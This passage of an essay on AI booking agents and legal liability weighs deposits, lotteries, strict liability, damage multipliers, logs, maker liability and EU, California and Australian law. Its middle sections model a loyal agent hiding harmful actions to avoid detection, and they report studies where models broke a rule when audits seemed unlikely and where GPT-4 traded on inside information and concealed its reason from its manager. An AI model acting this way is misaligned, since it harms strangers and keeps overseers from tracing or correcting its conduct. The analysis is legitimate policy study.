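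Defences that do work can block the wrong people. In October 2026, Meta's security system suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, an American protest group, for about 90 minutes during a day of demonstrations. The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension* reports that a tool based on Anthropic's Claude had been reading posts at roughly four times the normal rate, and that Meta apologised for the mistake. A booking agent that checks constantly can gain a far larger advantage than that, so a limit strict enough to make booking fair would probably block many harmless users.

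Restaurants have faced this problem since before personal agents were common. *Proprietários de restaurantes estão fartos dos bots que fazem reservas* (Estadão, 2023) cites a manager at the New York bar Double Chicken Please, who said staff could spot suspicious bookings by their jumbled email addresses or disconnected phone numbers. They often let the bookings stand anyway, because they didn't want to turn away a genuine guest. Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety testing company EquiStamp, expects the new defences to make browsing more annoying for people too, according to Infobae. If he is right, keeping agents out will also inconvenience people who don't use them.

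### Deposits, lotteries and proof of identity

A restaurant can change its rules so that constant checking is no longer worthwhile, instead of trying to recognise agents. A deposit that diners lose if they cancel late would discourage an agent from holding five tables and dropping four, because its owner would lose four deposits. Restaurant workers estimate that an empty table for two costs about $80 on average, according to Ynet, so a deposit of that size would roughly cover the loss. The restaurant has to collect the deposit at booking because, as Fox Business reports, people who use bots to resell tables often give invalid card details, so they can't be charged later.

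A refundable deposit does little to reduce competition for a single table, since a diner who intends to come expects to get the money back. A nonrefundable charge on top of the price of the meal does more, because it makes the table less valuable to win. If the charge is $80, a table that would have been worth $100 to the winner is worth only $20, and the ten agents together spend $18 competing for it instead of $90. The site could also charge for each request. The table below applies the contest model to these rules and to a lottery.

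| Rule | Requests for one table | Agents' cost of sending them | Paid to the site or restaurant | Average gain per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit or charge | 900,000 | $90 | $0 | $1 |
| One cent per request | About 8,900 | $0.89 | $89.11 | $1 |
| $80 charge for the winner | 180,000 | $18 | $80 | $0.20 |
| Lottery with one entry per diner | 10 | $0.001 | $0 | Almost $10 |

Charging for requests doesn't make the owners better off, but the site receives money that they would otherwise have spent on computing. The site could use it to lower the restaurants' fees, or keep it. Charging the winner benefits the restaurant and suits diners with plenty of money. Dorsia, a members' booking service, already charges between $200 and $25,000 a year and makes members pay a minimum amount in advance for each booking, according to *The restaurant reservation wars show no signs of slowing down* (Valinsky,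 2026). The advance payment helps prevent no-shows, but if it counts towards the meal, it reduces the value of the table only for people who would have spent less than the minimum.

A lottery is by far the best of these rules for the ten owners. The restaurant would accept requests for a day or so and then draw a name at random, so a fast agent would have no advantage over a person who entered during her lunch break. But more people would enter, since entering would take almost no effort. If a thousand people entered, each would have a one in a thousand chance, and a couple celebrating an anniversary would have no better chance than someone only vaguely interested in eating there.

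A lottery also fails if agents can enter under several names. An agent's chance of winning would then equal its share of the entries, as in the contest that the lottery was supposed to replace. If it cost $1 to set up a false name, each of the ten agents would enter nine names and the owners would again waste $90. The restaurant therefore needs proof that each entry belongs to a different person, such as a verified bank card or phone number. Restaurants willing to share this information could also enforce a joint limit on how many tables one person may hold.

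Requiring proof of identity has drawbacks. Diners would have to give more personal data to companies that could lose or misuse it, and some people have no bank card. A site that knows which diner made a request may still not know which company's agent sent it. A method called Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests to show which company they come from, but Fingerprint reports that Instinct doesn't use it. A loyal agent has no reason to identify itself if identified agents face stricter limits than anonymous ones, so websites would have to offer something in return, such as faster access or a place in the lottery.

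### A concierge for everyone

The contest model may make agents look worse than they are, because it starts with ten people who have equal chances, but the best tables have often gone to people with a concierge, an assistant or a friend in the restaurant. A nurse who is working when next month's tables come out at noon has little chance of getting one herself, but her agent can try for her. If everyone's agent is equally good, she has the same chance as a banker, and this may be worth some waste. Going back to telephone bookings could take that chance away, since she may not be free to call at eleven in the morning either.

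Agents can also give ordinary people some of the help that rich people get from lawyers. Ynet describes New York diners who use chatbots to write polished complaints to restaurants, with legal phrases and demands for compensation. A manager at a large restaurant group estimated that chatbots write about half of the complaint letters she receives. Some of these customers presumably have valid complaints that they would once have dropped because they didn't know how to write such a letter.

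Some customers use AI to take advantage of restaurants. One diner in Brooklyn ate everything he was served and left a 20% tip, then sent an AI-written demand for a full refund five minutes later. Restaurants have begun to answer such letters with AI, and card companies also use automated systems when customers dispute a charge. As in the contest for a table, each side has to spend more just to keep its position. But the restaurant can use AI to argue its case, while the people in a supermarket queue have nothing to argue theirs.

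How much agents even out people's chances depends on who has them and how much their owners can spend. Suppose one person would pay $300 for a table and another only $100, perhaps because the second has less money. If both do what is best for themselves in the contest, the first spends three times as much and gets the table three times out of four. Some people will also have no agent. In an OpenTable survey reported by Ynet, about 44% of Americans said they planned to use AI tools more to find and book restaurants in 2026, which leaves many who didn't. Someone who checks for a table twenty times by hand has almost no chance against agents that check thousands of times.

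### When everyone uses the same loophole

Heavy use of a loophole can also lead legislators or businesses to close it. A restaurant may not notice if one diner books five tables and drops four, but it will notice if half its customers do. Something like this happened with the resale of restaurant reservations in New York. Fox Business reports that no-shows at the group behind the COTE steakhouses rose to 25% of bookings in 2023, from the usual 5% to 10%. The state's law against unauthorised resale took effect in February 2025. If every agent found the same loophole within a week, the losses would be obvious much sooner, and legislators or businesses might act faster.

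This is a good reason to doubt that any single loophole would stay profitable for long. SocioHack's simulated rule-makers also reduced the gains from loopholes by closing them, although the model kept finding new ones for a while. But these fixes can block harmless uses too. United's ban, for example, also stops a traveller whose agent fills in the booking form while she watches.

Loopholes are also most likely to get fixed when the losses fall on someone who can change the rules. Restaurants acted against reservation resale because empty tables cost them money, and Amazon and United are protecting their own businesses. Diners who lose a table to a faster agent can't change the rules. If agents fill every table with people who turn up and pay, the restaurant loses little and may keep its rules, even if people without agents can no longer get in.

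## Can strict liability deter a loyal agent?

People who lose out to agents usually can't change a website's rules, but strict liability could help them by making an agent's owner or maker pay for the harm it does, even if no one was careless. Even a loyal agent considers damages that its owner would have to pay. Russell doubts that this would help, writing in a passage quoted in *Russell's Human Compatible* that strict liability "simply ensures that Robbie will act undetectably". This is true of some harms, although courts and legislators can make hiding them less attractive. Lawful harm is a bigger problem, because a loyal agent has no need to hide it.

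### Paying for every accident

The standard economic case for strict liability comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) supposes that an injurer spends *x* on care, which leaves a chance *r*(*x*) of an accident that costs a stranger *h*. The best level of care for everyone together minimizes *x* + *r*(*x*) × *h*. Under strict liability the injurer pays both parts of this sum, so even a completely selfish injurer chooses that level.

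Suppose an agent might crash a restaurant's booking system by searching it all night, and a crash would cost the restaurant $1,000. The agent's owner can pay for safeguards that make a crash less likely.

| Spent on safeguards per night | Chance of a crash | Expected damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100 | $100 |
| $20 | 3% | $30 | $50 |
| $60 | 2% | $20 | $80 |

An owner who must pay for every crash spends $20 on care. A negligence rule can produce the same result if the court knows these figures and treats $20 as reasonable care, because an owner who spends that much owes no damages.

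The owner uses the agent less under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose a night of searching is worth $35 to her. Under negligence, she runs the agent because it costs her only $20. Under strict liability, she also expects to pay $30 for crashes, so she leaves it off. This is better overall, because the search would cost $50 and gain only $35. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of a careful driver who goes out on a whim. If he is liable only for carelessness, he has no reason to consider the risk that each extra mile poses to pedestrians.

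This matters for agents because much of the harm they do comes from repetition. Strict liability also covers behaviour that a court can't observe. A court rarely knows how often a driver checked his mirror, so it can't include mirror checks in the standard of reasonable care. But a driver who pays for every accident has a reason to check. Similarly, a court could more easily establish whether an agent had a limit on its searches than how the model weighed its options.

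Under strict liability, people who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. The gym in Melbourne could have prevented its incident by checking who was cancelling a booking. Courts can deal with this by refusing claims from careless victims, but then they have to decide what counts as careless.

According to Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, courts generally limit strict liability to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. He thinks the second condition is a mistake. An agent that books restaurant tables would probably meet neither condition, so making its owner strictly liable would usually require a new rule.

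### When harm is worth the risk

Some harms are deliberate, or at least a predictable result of what the agent chooses. Strict liability makes the owner pay for these harms but doesn't forbid them, so a loyal agent will still cause them when the owner gains more than she pays. Suppose an action would cost a stranger $1,000, and the owner always had to pay that amount. If the action gained the owner $200, the agent would not take it. If it gained her $1,200, the agent would go ahead, the stranger would be fully compensated, and the owner would still be $200 better off.

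In practice, the owner pays only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to her and wins a claim. The detection probability, *p*, is the chance that all of this happens. Let *D* be the damages a court would order and *W* the wealth it could actually collect from her. She can't pay more than she has, so a loyal agent acts when

*b* > *p* × min(*D*, *W*)

where *b* is her benefit and min(*D*, *W*) is the smaller of the damages and her wealth. If she has plenty of money, damages of $1,000 deter the $200 action only when *p* is above 0.2. If the agent finds a way to do the same thing with a *p* of 0.02, the expected bill is only $20, and damages would have to exceed $10,000 to deter it.

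The formula leaves out any legal fees and the owner's dislike of risk, which may lead her to give up a likely gain of $200 to avoid a small chance of losing $1,000. Both make deterrence somewhat easier, but neither would usually make up for a detection probability of one in fifty.

Liability can substitute for Harriet's caring factor, since an agent that expects to pay for all the harm it does will act as if its owner valued a stranger's dollar as highly as her own. But if *p* is 0.02 and damages equal the harm, the agent will act as if she valued a stranger's dollar at only two cents.

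### Choosing a method nobody will notice

Suppose Robbie can take the $200 openly, with an even chance that the victim will make Harriet pay damages. He can also spend $50 of her money on hiding what he did, which reduces that chance to one in fifty. If nobody is liable, he acts openly and saves the $50. With damages of $1,000, acting openly would lose Harriet $300 on average, while hiding it would gain her $130. Under strict liability, Robbie therefore still causes the harm but hides it, and the victim will probably never be compensated.

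This is Russell's claim, and it is correct when hiding is easy and effective. People do the same. Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that when different ways of avoiding or evading tax carry the same penalty, rational taxpayers choose the ones the government is least likely to find, and that many real taxpayers do this. Sanchirico (2006) complains in *Detection Avoidance* that the theory of law enforcement largely ignores efforts to avoid detection, although they account for half of the problem in practice.

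But "simply ensures" is too strong, because agents can't always hide the harm they do. A robot that knocks over a shopper in a crowded store can't hide it from the witnesses. If hiding the harm cost Robbie more than $180, he would give up the plan. Liability can therefore deter a good deal of harm that is hard to conceal, even if it leads agents to hide some of the rest.

Russell also assumes that Robbie works out the expected penalty and acts on it, and some language models do something similar. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models by telling them to choose a supplier for a company that wanted to save money. An environmental rule required a certified supplier, which cost at least $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed the rule when the instructions mentioned no penalty. When told that an audit was unlikely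 and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed only 34% of the time. When told that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, it always obeyed.

Each result comes from at most 25 trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Results also varied a lot between models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash followed the rule every time, even with the small fine.

A purely loyal agent would have broken the rule when there was no penalty, so something other than the owner's interest must have restrained Gemini. Mentioning a small fine apparently weakened that restraint. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres in which more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, perhaps because the parents saw it as a price. A liability rule with low expected damages could thus make some agents behave worse than they would with no rule.

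*Business Arena* (2026) offers some evidence that penalties work better when they are hard to escape. In its simulated market, agents are fined for trading without the required approvals. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were never fined, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, or about $2,280 per violation. The stronger models may have just been better at following procedures, and the simulation didn't test what they would do if they could hide a violation.

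### Could courts multiply the damages?

If people escape liability most of the time, courts can make them pay more when they are caught. *Deterrence and Damages* describes the usual rule of dividing the harm by the chance of punishment. For a violation with a 25% chance of punishment, the penalty would be four times the harm. In Robbie's case, dividing $1,000 by 0.02 gives a penalty of $50,000. This is more than the $10,000 needed to deter an action that gains the owner $200. The larger penalty makes the expected payment equal to the full harm, so it deters any similar action that gains the owner less than $1,000.

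Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award damages greater than the harm only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Under this rule, an owner whose agent openly crashed a restaurant's computer, causing $1,000 of harm, would pay $1,000, but would pay much more if the agent had hidden what it did.

To set the multiplier, the court needs to know *p*, which depends on all the cases that never reached it. The agent can also change *p* after the court has fixed the multiplier. If courts multiply damages by 50 and Robbie finds a method with a *p* of 0.002, the expected bill falls to $100 and the action, which gains $200, is profitable again. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) credits the legal scholar Craswell with the general point that a simple multiplier works only if the chance of punishment doesn't depend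 on the circumstances of the case, a condition that fails when the agent picks its own method.

A better rule would set a different penalty for each method. If damages were $2,000 for the open method and $50,000 for the hidden one, expected damages would be $1,000 for both, and Robbie would have no reason to spend $50 on concealment. Stanley (1995), in *Optimal Penalties for Concealment of Crime*, shows that whenever a set of penalties leads criminals to conceal their crimes, society can do better by changing the penalties to remove that incentive. Raskolnikov likewise proposes a "self-adjusting penalty" for tax. Such penalties answer Russell's objection in principle, but they require courts to recognise concealment. An agent that could make deliberate harm look like an accident would owe only the smaller sum if caught.

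The law also limits how much a court can award. *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (2010) criticises the US Supreme Court for treating ten times the ordinary damages as a ceiling on punitive damages. Under that ceiling, a court could order Harriet to pay at most $11,000, including the original $1,000. At a *p* of 0.02, the expected bill is $220, which is just enough to deter Robbie, but at a *p* of 0.01 it is $110, which is too little.

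High multipliers also make courts' mistakes expensive. If a court wrongly decided that an agent had hidden an ordinary accident, the owner would owe $50,000 for $1,000 of damage. Careful people might then stop using agents for harmless tasks.

### Do logs make hiding harder?

An agent usually leaves more evidence than a person does. Its software can record every page it visited and every message it sent, and often the reasons it gave for its choices. Bird learned about the cancelled reservation from his own agent's messages. In the supplier experiment, the agents' written reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of the 6,743 violations that the researchers classified. An auditor who read that reasoning could easily have found most of these violations.

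But those models had no reason to hide anything, since nothing they wrote affected the chance of an audit. Okamoto and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 acted as a trader under pressure to perform. It traded illegally on inside information and then hid its real reason from its manager. A loyal agent that expected a court to read its reasoning would have a motive to leave out the incriminating parts.

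Logs also help with only one part of detection, tracing the harm to the person responsible. Suppose a victim has a 20% chance of noticing the harm, a 20% chance of then finding out who caused it and a 50% chance of then winning a claim, which gives a *p* of 0.02. Perfect logs that victims could consult would raise the chance of finding out who caused the harm to 100%, and *p* to 0.1. The expected bill for a $1,000 harm would then be $100, still too little to deter an action worth $200 to the owner. But damages of just over $2,000 would now deter it, so logs make the multiplier much more practical.

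Victims can't normally consult an agent's logs, which belong to its owner or maker. A diner who doesn't know that an agent beat her to a table has no reason to ask for them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that even when someone traces an agent to its owner, the owner may be dead, in another jurisdiction or unable to pay. It argues that the law must therefore also be able to hold agents themselves accountable. This would do little to deter a loyal agent, which would care about losing its own funds only if the loss hurt its owner.

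### Making the maker pay

Legislators could instead hold the maker strictly liable. This resembles vicarious liability, which *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) defines as the strict liability of a principal for an agent's misconduct. Shavell gives two main reasons for it. The liable party may know more about preventing the harm than the party that causes it, and it may have more money. Both reasons often apply to a large AI company, which can change how every copy of its agent behaves.

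Scale also makes the maker easier to catch. If its agents perform 10,000 hidden actions a month like Robbie's, a *p* of 0.02 produces about 200 successful claims, costing $200,000. The maker will notice these claims, even though a single owner would probably never face one. The maker may also gain much less than the owner from each action. If it earns only $5 in extra subscriptions each time an agent gains its owner $200, the $20 it expects to pay in damages per action is enough reason to build an agent that refuses.

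Maker liability works less well if the maker can pass the cost on to customers. In Shavell's 1980 paper, taxi drivers who are liable for accidents raise their fares, and people take fewer taxis. But an owner who gains $200 from a hidden action will still pay the maker an extra $20 for it. Maker liability therefore works best when customers pay a flat fee, so the maker can't charge more for harmful actions.

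A maker that only wants to reduce its legal bills also benefits when harms go unnoticed. Suppose half of the 10,000 actions use a method with a *p* of 0.04, which produces all 200 claims, and the other half use a method that victims never detect. The maker studies the claims and retrains its agents to avoid the first method. If the agents then switch to the second method, claims fall to zero, but strangers still lose $10 million a month. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because complaints may be the only evidence of harm that the company looks at.

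Strict liability may discourage the maker from looking for the undetected harm. If an audit found half of the 10,000 actions and the victims learned about them, the monthly bill would rise from $200,000 to $5 million. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares strict liability with rules that reduce a company's liability if it has a compliance programme or reports wrongdoing. Such a discount would work here only if the maker expected to pay less by reporting harm than by keeping quiet. Keeping quiet has an expected cost of only $20 per action when damages are $1,000, so even a generous discount wouldn't help unless courts also multiplied the damages for harm the maker concealed.

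Deliberate concealment would be riskier for a company than for Robbie. Many employees would know that the company had trained an agent to hide things from victims, and one of them might tell a regulator. Maker liability is therefore fairly effective against a company that plans to build an undetectable agent, but less effective against one whose training produces such an agent by accident.

The maker might also argue that it couldn't have foreseen what its agent would do. Kolt suggests liability for those who design, deploy and supervise agents, but notes that agency law limits liability to foreseeable harm. Shavell objects that such limits give people less reason to find out about risks. He also points out that almost any accident looks unforeseeable if described in enough detail. A maker whose agent regularly finds methods nobody thought of could therefore use this excuse often.

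### Lawful harm costs the owner nothing

All of these replies assume that the victim has a legal claim. Even strict liability requires a loss that the law compensates, so for lawful harm *D* is zero. The condition for acting becomes *b* > 0, so a loyal agent causes the harm whenever doing so benefits its owner at all. Raising the detection probability or multiplying *D* by fifty does not change this condition.

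Complete logs and a rich, strictly liable maker would therefore not help a diner who lost the last table to a faster agent. This fits SocioHack's results, where multiplying the penalties barely reduced the share of loopholes the model found.

Strict liability may even lead agents to cause more harm by lawful means. *Good Faith and Law Evasion* observes that laws with penalties can defeat themselves because people learn from them how to reshape harmful conduct to escape the penalty. Suppose an owner gains $200 if her agent crashes a rival's booking page, and $150 if it holds five tables until the last moment. Without liability, the agent crashes the page. If she has to pay for the crash, it holds the tables. This is an improvement if the empty tables do less harm than the crash would have, but the restaurants that lose customers now cannot claim compensation.

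Taking away the owner's gain wouldn't solve the problem either. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals to make AI companies give up profits they earned unjustly at other people's expense. This could help when harm is hard to estimate, because a court wouldn't have to measure what each victim lost. But the court would still have to find the profit unjust, and profit from a lawful booking normally isn't. Even when the gain is unlawful, an owner who makes $200 each time and has to give it up one time in fifty still keeps an average of $196.

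### Fifty cents each

Some losses are too small for anyone to sue over, even when the law provides a remedy. Suppose an agent gains its owner $200 by costing 10,000 people 50 cents each, perhaps through charges they had a legal right not to pay. The total harm is $5,000, but *p* is practically zero because no sensible person would sue over 50 cents. The agent therefore goes ahead, even though the harm is 25 times the owner's gain.

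Shavell explains that victims sue only when their own loss exceeds the cost of suing, although a lawsuit may have other benefits that they don't consider. In his example, a $1 precaution would reduce the chance of a $100 loss from 100% to 1%. Suing costs the victim $200, so she won't do it, and the injurer has no reason to spend the dollar. If victims did sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and the total expected cost would be only $4, including the rare lawsuit.

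Victims can sometimes sue together, but legal costs are high. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Few lawyers would take a joint claim for $5,000. If the agent caused the same harm every day for a year, the claim would total about $1.8 million and be much more realistic. Making the agent's maker liable also helps, because victims of different owners' agents could all sue one company.

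A public regulator could also act without waiting for victims. It could fine the owner $5,000 or more without finding all 10,000 people. But it would still have to notice a loss that most of the victims had missed, and it would need a law that made the conduct an offence.

### Owners who cannot pay

High damages don't deter an owner who can't pay them. If a court can take only $300 from Harriet, her expected bill is $150 even with a 50% chance of being caught, so Robbie still takes the $200. If *p* is 0.02, no award will deter him unless she has more than $10,000. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* treats the money a court can reach, rather than the size of the award, as the real limit on liability. This limit matters more when agents are cheap, because someone with very little money can now run software that does a lot of damage.

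Insurance can help, but people who can't pay for the harm they cause have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $10,000 insures against a $100,000 claim, and most of the premium pays for losses she would never have borne herself. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that the law has to require insurance in such cases, and cites evidence from environmental liability that these requirements can improve outcomes.

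Insurance pays the victim, but it can make the owner less careful. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance alone creates this problem, and reports that insurers already sell policies for AI liability. An insurer that could inspect agents might charge more to cover reckless ones, which would give owners a reason to choose safer ones. But the insurer, like the maker, loses money only on harms that lead to claims, so it has no financial reason to charge extra for an agent whose victims never find out they were harmed.

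A tax on risky behaviour can deter some people whom liability can't. Shavell imagines a firm with $100,000 whose pollution has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The firm couldn't pay for the accident, but it could pay a tax of $10,000, the expected harm, each time it polluted. A state could tax an agent's requests or reservations in the same way, without waiting for anyone to suffer a loss or bring a claim. But the state would have to decide in advance what to tax and know how much harm each request or reservation does on average.

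### Should more losses count?

A legislature could deal with lawful harm directly by giving more people a right to compensation. If *D* equaled the harm, a loyal agent would again have a reason to avoid actions that cost others more than they gain its owner. But a general right to compensation would also cover losses from ordinary competition.

Suppose a new café would earn $40,000 a year, save its customers $30,000 through lower prices and take $50,000 of profit from an older café. The newcomer, the customers and the old café together would be $20,000 better off. But if strict liability made the newcomer compensate the old café, the newcomer would lose $10,000 a year and wouldn't open. The rule would deter a worthwhile business because the newcomer would pay for all of the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Agents that find cheaper shops for their owners cause similar losses to other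 shops, and most people would want them to continue.

Restaurant tables pose a different problem. If ten people want a table worth $100 to each of them, the nine who miss it have lost $100 between them, not $900, because only one of them could have had it, and a court can't know which one. It could give each of them a ninth of the $100, much as courts sometimes divide damages according to the chance that a particular company caused an injury. But a claim for $11 is hardly worth bringing, and anyone could pretend to have wanted the table.

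The same loss occurs when a person books the table by hand. If everyone who got a table had to compensate the people who missed out, ordinary dinner reservations would lead to legal disputes. If only people who used agents had to pay, a nurse who used one because she was at work would owe money, while a banker whose human assistant booked the table would not.

Legislators could limit the new right to losses that are mostly waste, such as the four tables that stay empty after an agent cancels 31 minutes before dinner. Restaurants can see which account made each booking, so *p* would be fairly high, and ordinary competition would be safe. But the legislature would have to identify each wasteful practice, and the agent could switch to one not yet on the list.

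A broader rule could require payment for any unreasonable loss that an agent causes. This would cover practices nobody predicted, but a court would have to decide whether the agent's conduct was reasonable, and avoiding that question was part of the appeal of strict liability.

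## Which liability rules apply to AI agents now, and which are proposed?

When an AI agent harms a stranger, courts apply older rules about careless people, faulty products and broken contracts. Lawmakers in Europe and California have adapted some of these rules to AI, mainly by making it easier for victims to prove a claim. Legal scholars want to go further, for example by making owners liable for their agents as employers are for their employees. Such changes could help the person who lost a place on the gym's waitlist, but do much less for someone harmed by lawful conduct.

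### Who could the displaced gym member sue?

An AI agent can't be held liable itself because software is not a legal person, as the lawyer Hayden Delaney told ABC News after the Melbourne incident. According to The Next Web, he said liability might instead fall on the agent's user, the designer of the agent program, the company that developed the model, or the business whose system had the flaw. In the Melbourne case, these are respectively Andrew Bird, the people behind OpenClaw, Anthropic, and the gym or its software supplier.

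Delaney thought a reckless user, or a company with a defective service, might be liable under existing Australian law. Liability would depend largely on what Bird had authorised, which risks were foreseeable, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce.

The last condition favours Bird because booking himself a pilates class isn't trading, but the companies are trading. Australian consumer law requires businesses to provide services with due care and skill, and booking software that lets anyone cancel another person's place may well fall short of that standard. The displaced member presumably had a contract with the gym, so the gym may be the easiest defendant, although it gained nothing from the removal.

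Claude generated the request to cancel the booking and OpenClaw sent it, so their makers could each blame the other. OpenClaw runs on whichever model its user picks, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in April over the cost of running it. A court would have to decide which maker was responsible for stopping the request.

Cases are simpler when a company's own software misleads a customer. *The Secret Agent*, by the Australian law firm Clayton Utz, cites a ruling against Air Canada, whose chatbot had misled a customer. The tribunal held that a chatbot is not a separate legal entity and ordered the airline to pay damages. But Air Canada ran the chatbot and sold the ticket, whereas the displaced gym member had probably never dealt with Bird, OpenClaw or Anthropic.

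American agency law also treats software as a tool. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the law that American courts often follow, a computer program can't be a legal agent. It is an instrument of the person using it, and an unexpected malfunction has the same legal consequences as that of any other instrument. This works well for contracts. If Bird's agent books a class, Bird owes the fee. When an agent harms a stranger, the usual test is negligence. An owner whose agent cancels a stranger's booking is liable if he ran the agent carelessly, just as he would be if he carelessly set up a ladder and it fell on a passer-by.

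The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity won't settle these questions, because it concerns what a website can forbid.

### Europe's rule for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly counts software as a product. The text with the explanatory recitals, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), adds that this applies whether the software runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

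The EU directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Products put on the market before that date stay under the old rules. Those rules define "product" in a way that leaves it unclear how far they cover software.

Each member state must pass its own law to implement the directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as having done so by July 2026, with drafts in twelve other countries, including Germany. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

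Liability under the directive is strict, but the victim must still prove a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. An agent that deletes strangers' records might be defective. An agent that merely keeps searching for tables is harder to call unsafe.

The directive makes it easier for victims to prove a defect. A victim who shows her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an agent's logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The German law also lets courts order disclosure from outsiders, such as software and service providers, but an outsider's refusal doesn't create that presumption. Even without a refusal, the court must presume a defect if proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons and the victim shows a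 defect is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, and they can help only a victim who already suspects an agent.

Makers lose some familiar defences. A company that controls its agent's updates can't escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect. It also can't reduce what it owes the victim because someone else contributed to the harm, such as a gym with careless software, or exclude its liability in its terms of use. But it owes nothing if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, a defence that could matter a great deal for inventive agents.

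The directive doesn't cover free, open-source software developed or supplied without a commercial purpose. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the whole product. The case is harder when a hobbyist combines a free agent program with a paid model, roughly as Bird did. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't take responsibility for a component merely by making it technically possible to connect one. The makers of an agent program that accepts any model could rely on this, and the victim might have to show that the model itself was defective.

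### The waitlist was the gym's data

The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Victims can also claim the resulting financial losses, such as income lost while injured, but they can't claim for a financial loss that occurs without any of these harms.

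If an agent tidying a folder that its owner shares with a friend deletes the friend's holiday photographs, the friend could claim the cost of recovering them. If she has a free backup, she may have lost nothing that the directive would compensate.

The displaced gym member also lost something through a change to data, but the data were the gym's. The directive excludes data that anyone uses for professional purposes, even if they also have a private use, whereas it excludes physical property only if the owner uses it exclusively for work. According to the recitals, the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. A gym uses its waitlist to run a business, so the member would almost certainly get nothing under the directive for losing her place.

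The diner who loses a table to a faster agent hasn't suffered any of the listed kinds of damage either. A restaurant whose computer crashes under an agent's requests has suffered one. But because the restaurant is a business and the computer is professional property, it would have to rely on other law.

Member states can't add these financial losses to the product rule, because the directive forbids them to make it stricter. But they can keep or create liability on other grounds, so a country could still make owners pay for financial losses their agents cause, even when the software wasn't defective.

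### A European proposal that failed

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It could have applied to claims against owners as well as makers, and would have covered any loss recognised by national law, so it might have been more useful to the gym member than the product rule.

The EU proposal would have made it easier for victims to link a company's fault to its AI agent's harmful output. If a company skipped a legally required safety check and its agent then harmed someone, the victim might be able to prove that the company skipped the check but not that the check would have changed what the agent did. Under the proposal, she would have had to show the company's fault, a reasonable likelihood that the fault influenced the agent, and that the agent's output led to her loss. The court could then have presumed the link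 between the fault and the output unless the company disproved it. For systems outside the EU's high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

The presumption would rarely have applied to a private owner like Bird. The victim would have had to show that Bird materially interfered with how the system operated, or that he failed to set operating conditions he was required and able to set.

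Industry groups considered the proposal unnecessary given the new product rules, and consumer groups objected that victims would still have to prove fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's law therefore still governs fault claims over AI agents.

### California takes away an excuse

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, shows that the bill's author had severe harms in mind, as it refers to cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

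Unlike the EU's product rule, the California law applies to owners as well as makers. But it creates no new right to compensation, so a victim must still win under an existing rule. One such rule, cited in the Legislature's analysis of the bill, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

Late amendments to the law in the state senate made clear that a defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If Bird lived in California and the displaced member sued him, he couldn't defend himself by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but he could argue that no reasonable user would have expected it to cancel a stranger's booking, and that the supplier of the booking software was mostly to blame.

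The argument that AB 316 forbids an owner to make relies on much the same facts as the one it permits, so the law may change fewer outcomes than its wording suggests. But the argument that the harm was unforeseeable will get weaker with time. An owner who has read about the gym case and then asks an agent to move him up a waitlist can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen what might happen.

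### Treat the owner like an employer

In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), the legal scholar Anat Lior proposed a stricter rule based on *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. She compares an AI system to an employee and the person or company behind it to the employer.

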